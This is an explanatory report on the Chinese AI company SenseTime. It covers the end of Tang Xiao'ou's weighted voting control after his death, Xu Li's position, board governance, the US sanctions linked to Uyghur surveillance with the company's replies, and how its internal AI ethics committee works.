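# SenseTime's leaders, from Tang Xiao'ou's founding to the SenseNova models

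## How control of SenseTime passed from Tang Xiao'ou to Xu Li

SenseTime (商汤科技) is a Chinese artificial intelligence company with head offices in Shanghai and Hong Kong. It began in computer vision, software that recognises faces, objects and scenes in images and video. Today most of its revenue comes from generative AI, which produces text and images. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 30 December 2021, slightly later than planned because of US sanctions. In 2025 the company had revenue of RMB 5.01 billion and lost RMB 1.78 billion, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

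This section concerns six of SenseTime's founders. Tang Xiao'ou (汤晓鸥, 1968–2023), a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, started the company and was its largest shareholder until he died. Xu Li (徐立) is executive chairman and chief executive, responsible for strategy, business development and daily operations. Wang Xiaogang (王晓刚) is chief scientist and supervises the research team. Lin Dahua (林达华) is also a chief scientist, responsible for large AI models and the computing infrastructure they run on. Yang Fan (杨帆), a vice president, runs that infrastructure, which the company calls SenseCore and also rents to customers. Xu Bing (徐冰) handled fundraising and strategic investment and was secretary to the board until he left the board in 2025.

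Tang controlled SenseTime through his voting power, most of which ended under a Hong Kong listing rule on the day he died. Tang's votes did not pass to Xu Li, whose control, to the extent he has it, comes from positions he already held while Tang was alive. At the end of 2025, the largest single block of votes belonged to Tang's widow, who is not on the board.

### From a university laboratory to a company

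According to *China ‘AI dragon’ SenseTime plunges after surprise death of U.S.-sanctioned firm’s co-founder* (Chan and Cheng, 2023), Tang studied underwater robotics and computer vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and received his doctorate there in 1996. He founded the Multimedia Laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) in 2001 and worked at Microsoft Research Asia from 2005 to 2008. His co-founders came largely from the same institutions. Wang Xiaogang and Lin Dahua both took a master's degree at CUHK and a doctorate at MIT, then returned to Hong Kong to teach. Xu Li received his doctorate from CUHK in 2010, stayed as a postdoctoral fellow until 2013 and then joined the computer maker Lenovo as a research scientist. Yang Fan had spent eight years as an engineer at Microsoft in China.

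The laboratory's best-known results, from 2014, are in face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The standard test at the time was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people from the internet. Researchers ran their software on 6,000 fixed pairs of these photographs and reported the share it judged correctly. In April 2014, Lu and Tang reported 98.52% (about 89 mistakes) in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*, compared with 97.53% (about 148 mistakes) for people.

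The human figure comes from people who saw only a tightly cropped face. People who saw the whole photograph scored 99.20%. Two months later, *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification*, by Sun, Wang Xiaogang and Tang (2014), reported 99.15%, within three mistakes of that score, although its software still used only the face.

Their system, DeepID2, used neural networks to turn a face into a list of numbers, and they trained the networks on two tasks at once. In the first, a network had to identify the person in a photograph from among 8,192 celebrities, which pushed the lists for different people apart. In the second, it received photographs in pairs. Training penalised any distance between two lists from the same person, but penalised lists from different people only if they were closer than a set margin. Both tasks were needed, because the first alone left the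 lists for one person too scattered and the second alone let those for different people start to overlap. The lists were best when the second task was given a small weight. The finished system combined lists from 25 patches of each face, and nobody in the training photographs appeared in the test.

After that, there was little room for improvement. *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014) reported that a successor, DeepID2+, reached 99.47% in December 2014. *DeepID3* (2015) then tried much deeper networks and found no gain. Three of the test pairs had wrong labels, and with those corrected both systems scored 99.52%.

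"Better than people at recognising faces" is therefore a bigger claim than the experiments support, because the test only compared pairs of photographs. Finding one face among many is harder, as the DeepID2+ paper points out. Still, the laboratory had something it could sell, since comparing two photographs is roughly what a door lock or a phone log-in has to do. Lu and Tang listed both kinds of use, along with surveillance, in their opening paragraph.

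SenseTime followed within months. Its parent company was incorporated in the Cayman Islands on 15 October 2014, and Tang's holding company, Amind, became the sole shareholder in February 2015, according to the *History and Corporate Structure* chapter of SenseTime's 2021 share prospectus. Xu Li counts as a co-founder, but he stayed at Lenovo until March 2015 and didn't join the board until that December.

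Tang never became a full-time businessman. Employees called him "Teacher Tang" because he had kept his university post throughout, according to an article in the Shanghai newspaper *Liberation Daily* that SenseTime reprinted. SenseTime's *Passing Away of Prof. Tang Xiao’ou* (2023) records that he was also director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, when he died. His main job at SenseTime was to design its research and innovation strategies, according to Caixin's *SenseTime Co-Founder Tang Xiao’ou Dies at 55* (2023). Xu Li ran the business. He signed the board's formal notice of the death, SenseTime's *Passing of the Controlling Shareholder and Executive Director* (2023), as executive chairman and chief executive two days after Tang died, so the company did not have to arrange a succession for its top two jobs.

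### Votes that could not be inherited

Tang controlled the company through weighted voting rights. Each Class A share, which only founders held, carries ten votes, and each Class B share, the kind that trades on the exchange, carries one. On a few reserved matters, such as changing the articles of association or appointing independent directors, every share carries one vote. Founders of technology companies like this structure because they can sell most of the equity and keep control of the company.

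At the listing Tang held 6,906,080,602 Class A shares through Amind and controlled another 1.89 billion Class B shares, according to *Relationship with Our Controlling Shareholders*, also from the prospectus. Yicai Global's *SenseTime Sinks After Chinese AI Startup's Co-Founder, Biggest Shareholder Dies* put his stake at 20.6% of the company, and The Bamboo Works' *SenseTime plummets on founder’s sudden death* put his votes at about 70%. Both figures are correct. Just before his death, SenseTime's shares carried some 101 billion votes in total. His Class A shares alone carried 69 billion, or 68%, enough to pass any ordinary resolution by himself. The Class B shares, if he still controlled them, bring the figure to 70%.

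Hong Kong permits extra votes only on conditions. Under Rule 8A.17 of the exchange's listing rules, a holder loses them if he dies, leaves the board, becomes unable to serve as a director or no longer meets the requirements for one. Heirs therefore receive the shares but not the tenfold vote. Tang died on 15 December 2023. Three days later, SenseTime's *Cessation of the Weighted Voting Rights of the Class A Shares* announced that his extra votes had ended and that his shares would become ordinary Class B shares, one for one.

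The total fell from 101 billion votes to 39 billion, and Tang's block fell from 68% of them to just under 18%. Everyone else's share rose as a result. Xu Li's Class A shares went from 2.8% of the votes to 7.3%, although he bought no shares. He, Wang Xiaogang and Xu Bing now had the only shares with ten votes each, and these carried 15.75% of the total, much more than before but still far short of control.

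After the news of Tang's death, SenseTime's shares fell by as much as 18.25% on Monday 18 December, to an all-time low, according to RTHK's *SenseTime shares take a hit after founder's death* (2023), and closed 11.1% down at HK$1.12. Willer Chen, an analyst at the brokerage Forsyth Barr Asia, told Chan and Cheng that the death was the direct cause and that a change in voting power could affect the business. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to concerns about control, because the stock had already fallen more than two-thirds from its listing price, and a few weeks earlier the short-seller Grizzly Research had accused SenseTime of inflating its revenue, which the company denied.

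SenseTime said Tang's death should have no material adverse effect on its daily management, which was believable given who had been managing it. The company could also point to a promise by the four founders with Class A shares not to sell any shares before the end of 2024. The promise covered Amind, so the largest block of shares could not be sold while the estate was being settled.

### Who holds the votes now

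Tang's shares went to his widow, Yang Qiumei, on 19 August 2024 and became Class B shares eight days later, as The Standard's *Yang receives US1b stake from late husband* reported. That made her the largest shareholder. She was then a managing director at the company that runs the Hong Kong stock exchange and an adviser to its chief executive, a post that Biometric Update's *Wife of late SenseTime co-founder inherits 20% stake worth $1.6B* also mentions. At the end of 2025 she still held all 6.9 billion shares through Amind.

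The group of founders with extra votes shrank again in 2025. AsianFin's *SenseTime Co-founder Xu Bing Steps Down* described Xu Bing as a protégé of Tang who had led efforts to raise more than $1 billion in 2017 and 2018, and reported that he had given up his executive post. SenseTime declined to comment. By June the company had confirmed that he would leave the board to lead its chip business. He had no disagreement with the other directors, according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the technology site TMTPost. He stepped down on 26 June at the annual general meeting, where shareholders elected Yang Fan and the chief financial officer, Wang Zheng, as executive directors. Under Rule 8A.17, which had also applied to Tang, Xu Bing's 104 million Class A shares lost their extra votes, and in January 2026 they became Class B shares.

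That left two people with ten votes a share. The count at the end of 2025, worked out from the shareholdings in the annual report, looks like this:

| Holder | Class A shares | Class B shares | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Qiumei (through Amind) | none | 6,906,080,602 | 6.91 billion | 15.34% |
| Xu Li | 286,317,668 | 570,386,529 | 3.43 billion | 7.63% |
| Wang Xiaogang | 223,526,705 | 310,785,171 | 2.55 billion | 5.66% |
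| Xu Bing (Class A only, one vote each) | 104,190,097 | not counted here | 0.10 billion | 0.23% |
| All other Class B shares | none | 32,022,751,228 | 32.02 billion | 71.14% |
| Total | 614,034,470 | 39,810,003,530 | 45.01 billion | 100% |

Xu Li has 3.43 billion of the 45.01 billion votes, or 7.63%. His Class A shares, which carry ten votes each, give him 2.86 billion, and his Class B shares give him 0.57 billion. He and Wang Xiaogang together have 13.3% of the votes, less than Yang Qiumei has alone. New shares have diluted everyone's holdings. Between Tang's death and the end of 2025, the total number of Class A and Class B shares grew from 33.5 billion to 40.4 billion, largely because the company was raising money.

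SenseTime still describes itself on the cover of its filings as controlled through weighted voting rights, and its 2025 report still says the structure lets its beneficiaries "exercise voting control". That was accurate when Tang had 70% of the voting rights, but it no longer is. The report also warns investors that the two beneficiaries may have interests that differ from those of other shareholders and can exert significant influence however the others vote. This warning is fair, since many small shareholders never vote and 13% of the voting rights makes up a larger share of the votes cast when turnout is low.

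Share awards could slightly change how the votes are divided. In September 2025 shareholders approved 600 million share units for Xu Li, 200 million each for Wang Xiaogang, Lin Dahua and Yang Fan, and 160 million for Wang Zheng. At the share price just before the vote, Xu Li's award was worth about HK$1.57 billion. The units turn into Class B shares in half-yearly steps between 2026 and 2031 if the recipients meet performance targets set by the board. If all the directors' units vest and nothing else changes, Xu Li will have about 8.7% of the votes. He sits on the three-member remuneration committee that approved the awards, but the scheme's rules also required shareholder approval, and he could not vote in favour.

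The filings do not support the claim that a Chinese state fund holds a "golden share" in SenseTime, meaning a small stake with special rights such as a veto or a board seat. Only the shares of Xu Li and Wang Xiaogang carry extra votes. Apart from the directors, the only holders on the company's list of disclosed interests are Yang Qiumei and Xu Bing. The e-commerce group Alibaba, which held 10.8% in December 2023, is no longer on the list. A state fund could own ordinary shares below Hong Kong's 5% disclosure threshold, but those would carry no special rights.

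A state stake in a subsidiary is harder to rule out, because golden shares in China are usually held in a mainland operating company and would not appear in the parent's list of shareholders. The annual report does rule one out at the company that operates SenseTime's data centre in Lingang, Shanghai. Yang Fan and another individual, Ma Kun, each own half of the firm that wholly owns it, and contracts pass control and profits to SenseTime. No state fund owns any part of these two companies, which brought in 37% of group revenue in 2025. For the remaining mainland subsidiaries, the claim is unsupported but not disproved.

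### Chairman and chief executive

Xu Li has so few votes that his position depends on the board. As of April 2026 it had nine members. Five are executives: Xu Li, Wang Xiaogang, Lin Dahua, Yang Fan and Wang Zheng. Fan Yuanyuan, a former private-equity investor, is a non-executive director. The company counts the other three as independent. Xue Lan is a Tsinghua University professor who also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Frank Lyn, who heads the audit committee, was a partner at PricewaterhouseCoopers, SenseTime's auditor, until 2019. Duncan Chiu, a member of Hong Kong's legislature, joined in May 2025, almost four months after a court disqualification order against him expired. The city's securities regulator had obtained the order in 2021.

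Executives have become a majority on SenseTime's board since Tang's death. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2023* lists seven directors, of whom three were executives. Independent directors now make up exactly one-third of the board, the minimum under the listing rules. The company fell below that minimum for eleven weeks in the spring of 2025, between the resignation of the independent director Li Wei and Chiu's appointment.

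Under Hong Kong's corporate governance code, a listed company should have different people as chairman and chief executive, or explain why it does not. Xu Li holds both posts at SenseTime. The board believes this ensures consistent leadership, makes planning more effective and lets the company decide and act quickly, without harming the balance of power. It says it will consider splitting the roles when the time is right, but has not given a date.

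The argument about speed has some merit for a company that has been changing its main business while losing money. But the board's task is to supervise the chief executive, and at SenseTime the chief executive leads the board. Four of the other eight directors work under him. According to the annual report, the chairman met the independent directors in 2025 without the other directors present. At most companies such a meeting would let them talk frankly about management, but SenseTime's chairman is also its chief executive. The share scheme's rules also let him decide awards to everyone below board level, which came to about 424 million units in 2025. However, he does not sit on the audit or corporate governance committees, and independent directors chair all four board committees.

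The shareholders are a stronger check on Xu Li, one that Tang never faced. A third of the directors must step down and seek re-election at each annual meeting, and every director must do so at least once every three years. Xu Li doesn't have enough shares to win that vote by himself. Any holder of 10% of the shares can also require the company to call an extra meeting. Yang Qiumei holds 17%, enough to do this alone, while Xu Li and Wang Xiaogang together hold 3.4%.

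## US sanctions over Xinjiang and the company's response

The US government has put SenseTime on three lists. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted its access to American technology, in December 2021 the Treasury restricted American investment in it, and in January 2025 the Pentagon named it a Chinese military company. The Commerce and Treasury decisions concerned the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who live mainly in Xinjiang, in north-western China. The Pentagon did not mention Xinjiang in its published reasons.

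SenseTime denies wrongdoing but has acknowledged that it had customers in Xinjiang. The Treasury says one of the company's subsidiaries advertised in its patent applications that it could recognise Uyghurs. How the police used SenseTime's software is much less clear. The sanctions did limited damage at first, partly because SenseTime's lawyers concluded that the Commerce and Treasury listings each covered only one subsidiary.

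### The Entity List

Exporters need a licence to send US technology to any organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 Chinese organisations to the list, effective 9 October 2019. Twenty belonged to the police system in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies, including SenseTime, its competitors Megvii and Yitu, and the camera maker Hikvision.

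The legal basis was section 744.11 of the Export Administration Regulations. It requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation to the Entity List by majority vote, but must vote unanimously to remove one.

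The committee found that the companies were enabling a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It made this finding about all eight together, and the notice has no details of what SenseTime sold, to whom or when.

In principle the listing was severe, because exporters need a licence to supply SenseTime with anything covered by US export rules, and the bureau presumes that it will refuse, except for a few categories such as protection against chemical agents. The listing also hurt SenseTime's academic ties. MIT, where three of the founders had studied, began reviewing a joint project with the company, according to WorldECR (2019), a trade publication on export controls, which cited Bloomberg.

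A year later, however, Feng and Xue (2020) found in *China's AI unicorns aim to reduce reliance on government surveillance business* that the sanctions had affected supplies less than the industry first feared. SenseTime's revenue kept growing, from RMB 1.85 billion in 2018 to 3.03 billion in 2019 and 3.45 billion in 2020. Growth slowed from 63% in 2019 to 14% in 2020, but the pandemic also began that year, so the sanctions may not be the cause.

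SenseTime also argued that most of the group was not on the list. The entry reads "Sense Time" and gives one address, in a Beijing science park. The company told investors in 2021, on the advice of the US law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, that the restrictions applied only to its subsidiary Beijing SenseTime. Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* noted that most people had read the listing more broadly. If the lawyers were right, a sister company in Shanghai could buy American chips for itself but would still need a licence to pass them to Beijing SenseTime, because the rule applies whenever the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user.

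Axios' *Scoop* (2021) presented the Shanghai subsidiary as a way around the sanctions. In July 2021 the copyright notice on SenseTime's website named Beijing SenseTime, and by 20 August it named Shanghai SenseTime. Beijing SenseTime was important to the group, owning 68 of the 100 patents that the group considered material to its business. But the new copyright notice is weak evidence of evasion. It is consistent with moving business to a company that could legally buy American goods, and it does not show whether any of those goods reached Beijing SenseTime.

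SenseTime warned in its 2021 share filing that a prolonged stay on the US list could make it less able to compete, Fortune (2021) reported. The company has since turned to Chinese chips.

### The Treasury's ban and the postponed listing

SenseTime opened its share offer in Hong Kong on 7 December 2021. It planned to sell 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 each, take orders until 10 December and start trading on 17 December, according to Gasgoo's *AI developer SenseTime’s HK IPO starts on Dec. 7th*.

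On 10 December, the day the company was due to set its share price, the US Treasury added SenseTime Group Limited to the NS-CMIC List of Chinese companies whose securities US persons may not buy. It announced this in *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*. The timing was awkward for SenseTime, but 10 December is Human Rights Day, and the announcement covered officials and organisations in several other countries.

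The legal basis was Executive Order 13959, as amended by Executive Order 14032, which covers companies that work or have worked in China's surveillance technology sector and companies that own them. The Treasury therefore had to show only that SenseTime Group Limited owned such a company, Shenzhen SenseTime, and not that SenseTime had taken part in any abuse. The ban on trading would take effect on 8 February 2022, and Americans who already held the securities would have a year from the Treasury's listing to sell them. The ban did not freeze SenseTime's assets or stop Americans from doing business with the company.

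On 13 December Xu Li signed a notice postponing the listing. SenseTime promised to refund share applicants in full and give the interest to a Hong Kong charity. A week later it reopened the offer at the same price range and published a *Supplemental Prospectus*, which explained why the company's lawyers believed the ban did not cover the shares on sale.

The Treasury had named SenseTime Group Limited, a wholly owned subsidiary with no publicly traded securities, but the company selling shares was its Cayman Islands parent, SenseTime Group Inc. The lawyers read the Treasury's published guidance as applying the ban only to the listed company, not to its parent or subsidiaries. They also argued that the parent's shares could not count as derivatives of the subsidiary's securities, because the subsidiary had none that were publicly traded. On this reading, the ban covered almost nothing, and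 Americans could still legally buy SenseTime's shares.

When it sold the shares, SenseTime excluded US investors because the rules might change, even though the ban may not have legally applied to them. It also warned that the Treasury could later extend the ban to the parent company.

*SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors* (Wei, 2021) reported that the overseas cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before the general sale, had gone. Two underwriters also left. Other buyers took the investors' place, with nine cornerstone investors agreeing to put in US$511.6 million, about 69% of the offer at the final price. They included two state-backed investors, the Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund and Shanghai Xuhui Capital, according to Caixin's *SenseTime Reopens IPO, Gets $512 Million From Cornerstones* (2021).

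The final offer price was HK$3.85, the bottom of the range. In its *Announcement of Offer Price and Allotment Results*, the company estimated that it would receive about HK$5.55 billion after costs, excluding any extra shares sold under an over-allotment option. The US$740 million reported in the press is the amount before costs, roughly HK$5.78 billion. An earlier figure of US$768 million matches what the same number of shares would have raised at the top of the range.

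Trading began on 30 December, thirteen days late, and the shares closed up 7.3% at HK$4.13. Kenny Ng, an analyst at Everbright Sun Hung Kai, said the market had already absorbed the news of the sanctions and the low price had left room for the shares to rise (Murdoch and Wu, 2021). At the listing ceremony, Xu Li described AI as basic infrastructure for the era, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Giant SenseTime’s Shares Pop on Delayed Hong Kong Debut*.

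Megvii had tried to list in Hong Kong in 2019. It told the exchange that Xinjiang had provided only 1% of its 2018 revenue and none in the first half of 2019. Fortune reported that the exchange's listing committee was not convinced, and Megvii eventually gave up and applied in Shanghai. SenseTime went public despite both a Commerce listing and a Treasury ban. The ban delayed its offering by two weeks and excluded American buyers, but SenseTime still sold every share it had planned to sell.

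### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon's notice adding SenseTime to its list of Chinese military companies is dated 2 January 2025, and the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, published it on 7 January. Wikipedia dates the addition to December 2024. Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish the list every year until the end of 2030.

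This time the US listed SenseTime Group, Inc., the parent company whose shares trade in Hong Kong, so SenseTime could not repeat the argument that only a subsidiary had been named. The listed companies disputed their inclusion, according to TechNode's *US Defense Department adds Tencent, CATL, SenseTime, and CloudWalk to military list* (2025).

The 2025 notice gave no reasons for listing individual companies, but the next one did. In June, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the Pentagon stated that SenseTime was indirectly affiliated with the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies. It also called SenseTime a contributor to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces, because of the company's affiliation with the industry ministry.

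These are weak reasons for calling SenseTime a military company. The Pentagon did not explain either affiliation, and it gave the same reasons for Alibaba and the search company Baidu. It did not accuse SenseTime of supplying the army or claim that the state owned part of the company. By contrast, it described Hikvision as directly affiliated with the People's Liberation Army and claimed that the state owned part of SenseTime's competitors CloudWalk and Yitu.

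*New Year, Updated List* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the list as mainly a way to "name and shame" companies, although it also affects research funding, defence supplies and lobbying firms. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has also been unable to award contracts to listed companies (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). This probably costs SenseTime little directly, since a Chinese AI company is unlikely to sell much to the US military. The damage to its reputation with other American customers and partners could be greater.

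Companies can ask the Pentagon to reconsider a listing, and it removed Megvii from the list in the same notice that added SenseTime. SenseTime was still listed in June 2026. The Commerce and Treasury notices set no end date, so those two measures presumably remain in force in late 2026.

### The evidence about Xinjiang

SenseTime's clearest link to policing in Xinjiang was a joint venture it set up in 2017 with Leon Technology, a surveillance company based there. According to Fortune (2021), SenseTime sold its 51% stake about six months before the Commerce Department's decision. Fortune says the stake was in Leon itself, while Wikipedia says it was in the joint venture. Either way, SenseTime held a majority of a Xinjiang surveillance business for more than a year. The U.S. Treasury later added Leon to the NS-CMIC List too (*Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, 2021).

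SenseTime may have continued to do business in Xinjiang after it sold its stake in the venture. KrASIA's *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions* reported that the company had acknowledged in its prospectus selling to customers in the region. Over the four years the prospectus covered, these sales were highest in 2019, the year SenseTime sold the stake, and they had stopped by the first half of 2021. An annual total doesn't show whether the 2019 sales came before or after the company left the venture. The disclosure is still some of the best evidence available, because SenseTime had no reason to invent Xinjiang customers while trying to sell shares.

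The Treasury's evidence was about what the software could do. It said Shenzhen SenseTime had developed face-recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. It added that the subsidiary had highlighted in patent applications its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks. Patent applications are strong evidence of what a company says it can do, since the company writes them itself and anyone can check them once they are public, but they don't show whether a customer ever used the technology.

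The public case that SenseTime's technology was actually used to monitor Uyghurs relies more on journalism. According to Axios's summary, the New York Times reported in April 2019 that SenseTime had provided face-recognition software that Chinese authorities used for this purpose. A 2020 profile in The Wire China attributed similar allegations to the US government and surveillance technology experts.

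In its notice, the Treasury also described the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang that holds biometric records of millions of Uyghurs and helps to decide whom to treat as a threat, but it did not say that SenseTime had supplied any part of it. Its accusation against CloudWalk six days later involved policing more directly. It said that CloudWalk had designed software to track minorities and alert the authorities when too many of them gathered.

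There is good evidence that SenseTime did business in Xinjiang, and fairly good evidence that it developed software to pick out Uyghurs. Police may plausibly have used SenseTime's software against Uyghurs, given the company's customers and its venture with Leon, but the US government has published little evidence that they did.

### The company's reply

SenseTime's broadest denial was that it did "not have any business in" Xinjiang and was not aware of anyone using its technology there. Quartz's *China’s new data laws are a risk factor in SenseTime’s IPO filing* quoted the denial in its coverage of the 2021 share offer. The first claim could have been true by then, because sales there had stopped, but it was misleading about the company's history. The second is harder to believe, since customers who buy software usually keep using it.

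SenseTime answered the Treasury within a day in its *Company Statement* (2021). "The accusations are unfounded and reflect a fundamental misperception of our Company," it wrote, and it regretted being "caught in the middle of geopolitical tension". It said that it had complied with local laws in all material respects and that its AI ethics committee kept its business to recognised ethical standards. No executive signed the statement, and it did not mention Uyghurs, Xinjiang or the patent applications.

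SenseTime also said that its sales in Xinjiang had complied with Chinese law. That may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because the US accused the Chinese authorities themselves of committing the abuses, and a sale could be legal in China and still contribute to them.

The directors, who included Xu Li, Wang Xiaogang, Xu Bing and the controlling shareholder, Tang, made a narrower defence in the supplemental prospectus, for which each of them accepted full responsibility. It described the group's products as intended for civilian and commercial uses, "not for any military application". This claim is relevant to the label "military-industrial complex", and the Pentagon has since published nothing specific to contradict it. However, it does not answer the Treasury's actual charge, because police surveillance is a civilian use.

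SenseTime's complaint about geopolitics is more convincing as a response to the Pentagon's list, because the stated reasons for that listing could apply to many large Chinese technology companies. The Treasury's charge was specific to SenseTime, but the company's statement neither explained why a subsidiary had applied for patents on recognising Uyghurs nor showed that the Treasury had misread the applications.

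## The AI ethics committee and the leaders' views on regulation

When SenseTime answered the US Treasury in December 2021, it cited its AI ethics committee, an internal body that reviews the ethical risks of its products. The committee has a detailed procedure and the formal power to keep a product off the market. However, SenseTime managers held most of the seats when the company last gave a full count, and its main ethics documents do not give the number of products the committee has reviewed or rejected.

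SenseTime's leaders also help write AI rules and standards. The company favours regulating harms that have already appeared, and has warned against a runaway race in both technology and regulation. Xu Li has spoken about governance several times, mostly in general terms.

### Who sits on the committee

SenseTime set up its AI ethics committee in January 2020. *商汤科技AI伦理与治理前沿实践* (2022), the company's report on its ethics work, presents this as a response to national policy, since China had created a national committee on the ethics of science and technology in October 2019. The US Commerce Department put SenseTime on the Entity List that same month, so the timing alone doesn't show which event mattered more.

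At the time of the share offer in 2021, the committee had six members. Four were senior managers, according to SenseTime's prospectus. The other two were Ji Weidong, a former dean of the law school at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Xue Lan, an independent director of SenseTime. In a press release a few weeks earlier, SenseTime (2021) had described both academics as external advisers. Xue was not part of the management, but as a director he had duties to the company, so the committee had one or two outsiders, depending on whether he counts as one.

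The 2022 report again lists four executives and two outside experts as members, and adds that the committee answers to the group's board. Zhang Wang (张望), a vice president, chairs the committee and was still in the post when it published a handbook, *商汤科技AI伦理与治理* (2025). The handbook does not give the number of members or name the others. Outside members need a nomination from the board or from at least two internal members, according to SenseTime's web page *AI Ethics and Governance*.

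### What the committee asks of a product

*AI 可持续发展白皮书* (2020) set out SenseTime's original four principles, which covered ethics, public benefit, industry and finance, and trustworthiness. In 2021 the company replaced them with three: AI should support sustainable development, put people first, and remain under human control. The second includes human rights, privacy and a promise to minimise bias arising from ethnic origin, among other things.

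SenseTime describes its overall approach as "balanced development", but it gives more weight to development. A heading in its *平衡发展的 AI 伦理观* (2021) calls the right to development the greatest social responsibility and human right. In its 2022 report, the company even used the principle of human control to warn against holding back technological progress.

SenseTime explains in the 2025 handbook that a team proposing an AI product starts a review by opening a ticket on an internal platform and filling in a self-assessment. Ethics staff then grade the product by its possible effects on safety, individual rights, fair markets, public security and the environment. The grades run from E0 (no ethical risk) through E1 (low), E2 (medium) and E3 (high) to E4 (prohibited). They are based on 36 indicators under 11 headings, such as privacy, freedom from bias and respect for human rights.

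A team with an E4 product must redesign it or give it up. For products graded E1 to E3, the ethics staff send the team a checklist for the development stage and review the answers before release. If the product fails, the team can fix the problems and apply again. After release, the ethics staff follow up on every E3 product and on some E2 products, which they pick at random or because something about them needs attention. The staff can ask the business team to arrange interviews with customers and users.

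The prospectus states that SenseTime can refuse a proposal, end a project under way or withdraw a product from sale. The ethics staff normally have a veto, because a product needs their approval before release. The published procedure does not say who settles a dispute between them and a business head, or whether Xu Li could overrule a refusal. The committee's members probably see only the most difficult cases, since the handbook gives them strategy and major decisions and leaves the daily work to a secretariat.

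SenseTime says that by 2022 all its AI products had to go through this review. The prospectus, the 2022 report, the 2025 handbook and the ethics chapter of SenseTime's *Sustainability Report 2024* contain no count of reviews, E4 grades, refusals or withdrawals. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the review is strict or passes everything. The committee's goals for 2026 and 2027 include publishing reports on its ethics reviews, which would help outsiders judge if the reports included refusals.

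### How independent it is

The ethics committee answers to the board but is not one of its four committees, which cover audit, remuneration, nomination and corporate governance. Managers have a majority on the board, as they did on the ethics committee at the last count. In its 2025 annual report, SenseTime briefly mentions an ethical review covering the whole life of a model, but gives no figures.

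The two academics also had ties to SenseTime through their universities. Ji Weidong heads a research centre on computational law and AI ethics that SenseTime and Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded in March 2021. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, and in April 2021 SenseTime became a vice-chair member of that institute's strategic cooperation committee. The two men are the only outsiders SenseTime has named, and their institutes' work with the company makes their independence harder to trust, though it doesn't show that either is lenient with SenseTime.

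In 2024 a third party also audited SenseTime's ethics rules, its review platform and a set of review projects, but the company did not name the auditor or publish the findings in its sustainability report. In January 2025 SenseTime passed a pilot certification scheme for ethics committees, which the science ministry and the market regulator had launched together. These checks are better than none, but the scheme certifies a management system, and a company with sound procedures can still make bad decisions.

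SenseTime deserves some credit for voluntarily setting up an ethics committee in 2020, a step that is now becoming a legal duty. The science ministry did not publish draft rules on such committees until April 2023. Those rules said that organisations working in ethically sensitive fields should set them up. Under later draft measures specifically on AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers are to build ethics requirements into the entire process.

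### Whether it answers the Xinjiang charges

The simplest objection to SenseTime's use of the committee as a defence is that the committee did not yet exist when the company's sales in Xinjiang peaked or when it had its surveillance venture there, so it could not have reviewed either at the time.

The committee could have reviewed past work, since SenseTime can withdraw products already on sale. The software for picking out Uyghurs that the Treasury described would be very hard to reconcile with the promise to minimise ethnic bias. A published finding on the patent applications would have been a good test of the committee. But the 2022 report, the company's 2023 white paper on large models and the 2025 handbook never mention Xinjiang or Uyghurs.

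A product review can also identify only some of the ethical risks, because much of the risk depends on the customer. The same face-recognition software can open an office door or identify a person on a police list. SenseTime relies on customers to cooperate with its follow-up, and a police force has little reason to tell a supplier's ethics staff whom it is watching.

SenseTime argues that it controls both its product and how customers use it. It told investors that its contracts generally require customers to promise not to use the technology for illegal, unethical or inappropriate purposes, and that it can end a contract if it learns that a customer has broken this promise. It also checks whether customers had permission to collect their data. The committee may have contributed to the end of the company's sales in Xinjiang, though SenseTime does not claim this in its ethics papers.

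SenseTime also points out that a United Nations guide to AI strategies lists its 2020 white paper as a reference, and that its ethics work won an award from the Chinese edition of *Harvard Business Review*. Neither amounts to an investigation of its sales. The defence is reasonable for products developed since 2020 if the reviews are as strict as the company says, but it does not apply to the charges about what SenseTime developed and sold before then.

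### The leaders as rule-makers

Xue Lan has the most influential role, as chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance. He also sits on SenseTime's board, which gives the company a director who understands regulation unusually well but creates a possible conflict of interest whenever his committee advises on rules that could cost the company money.

Several executives also work on AI rules and standards. Lin Dahua chairs a working group on large-model standards at the IEEE, an international engineering body. Yang Fan became a governance adviser to Shanghai's AI pilot zone in July 2021. Zhang Wang joined the industry ministry's technical committee on AI standards in December 2024, and six months later became joint head of the AI governance group in the national standards organisation.

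In 2019 SenseTime began leading China's national working group on face-recognition standards, and by the end of 2024 it had contributed to 34 standards on AI ethics, 13 of them international. Standards bodies need people who know the technology, and many of those people work for companies like SenseTime. Relying on them risks letting a leading supplier write tests that suit its own products.

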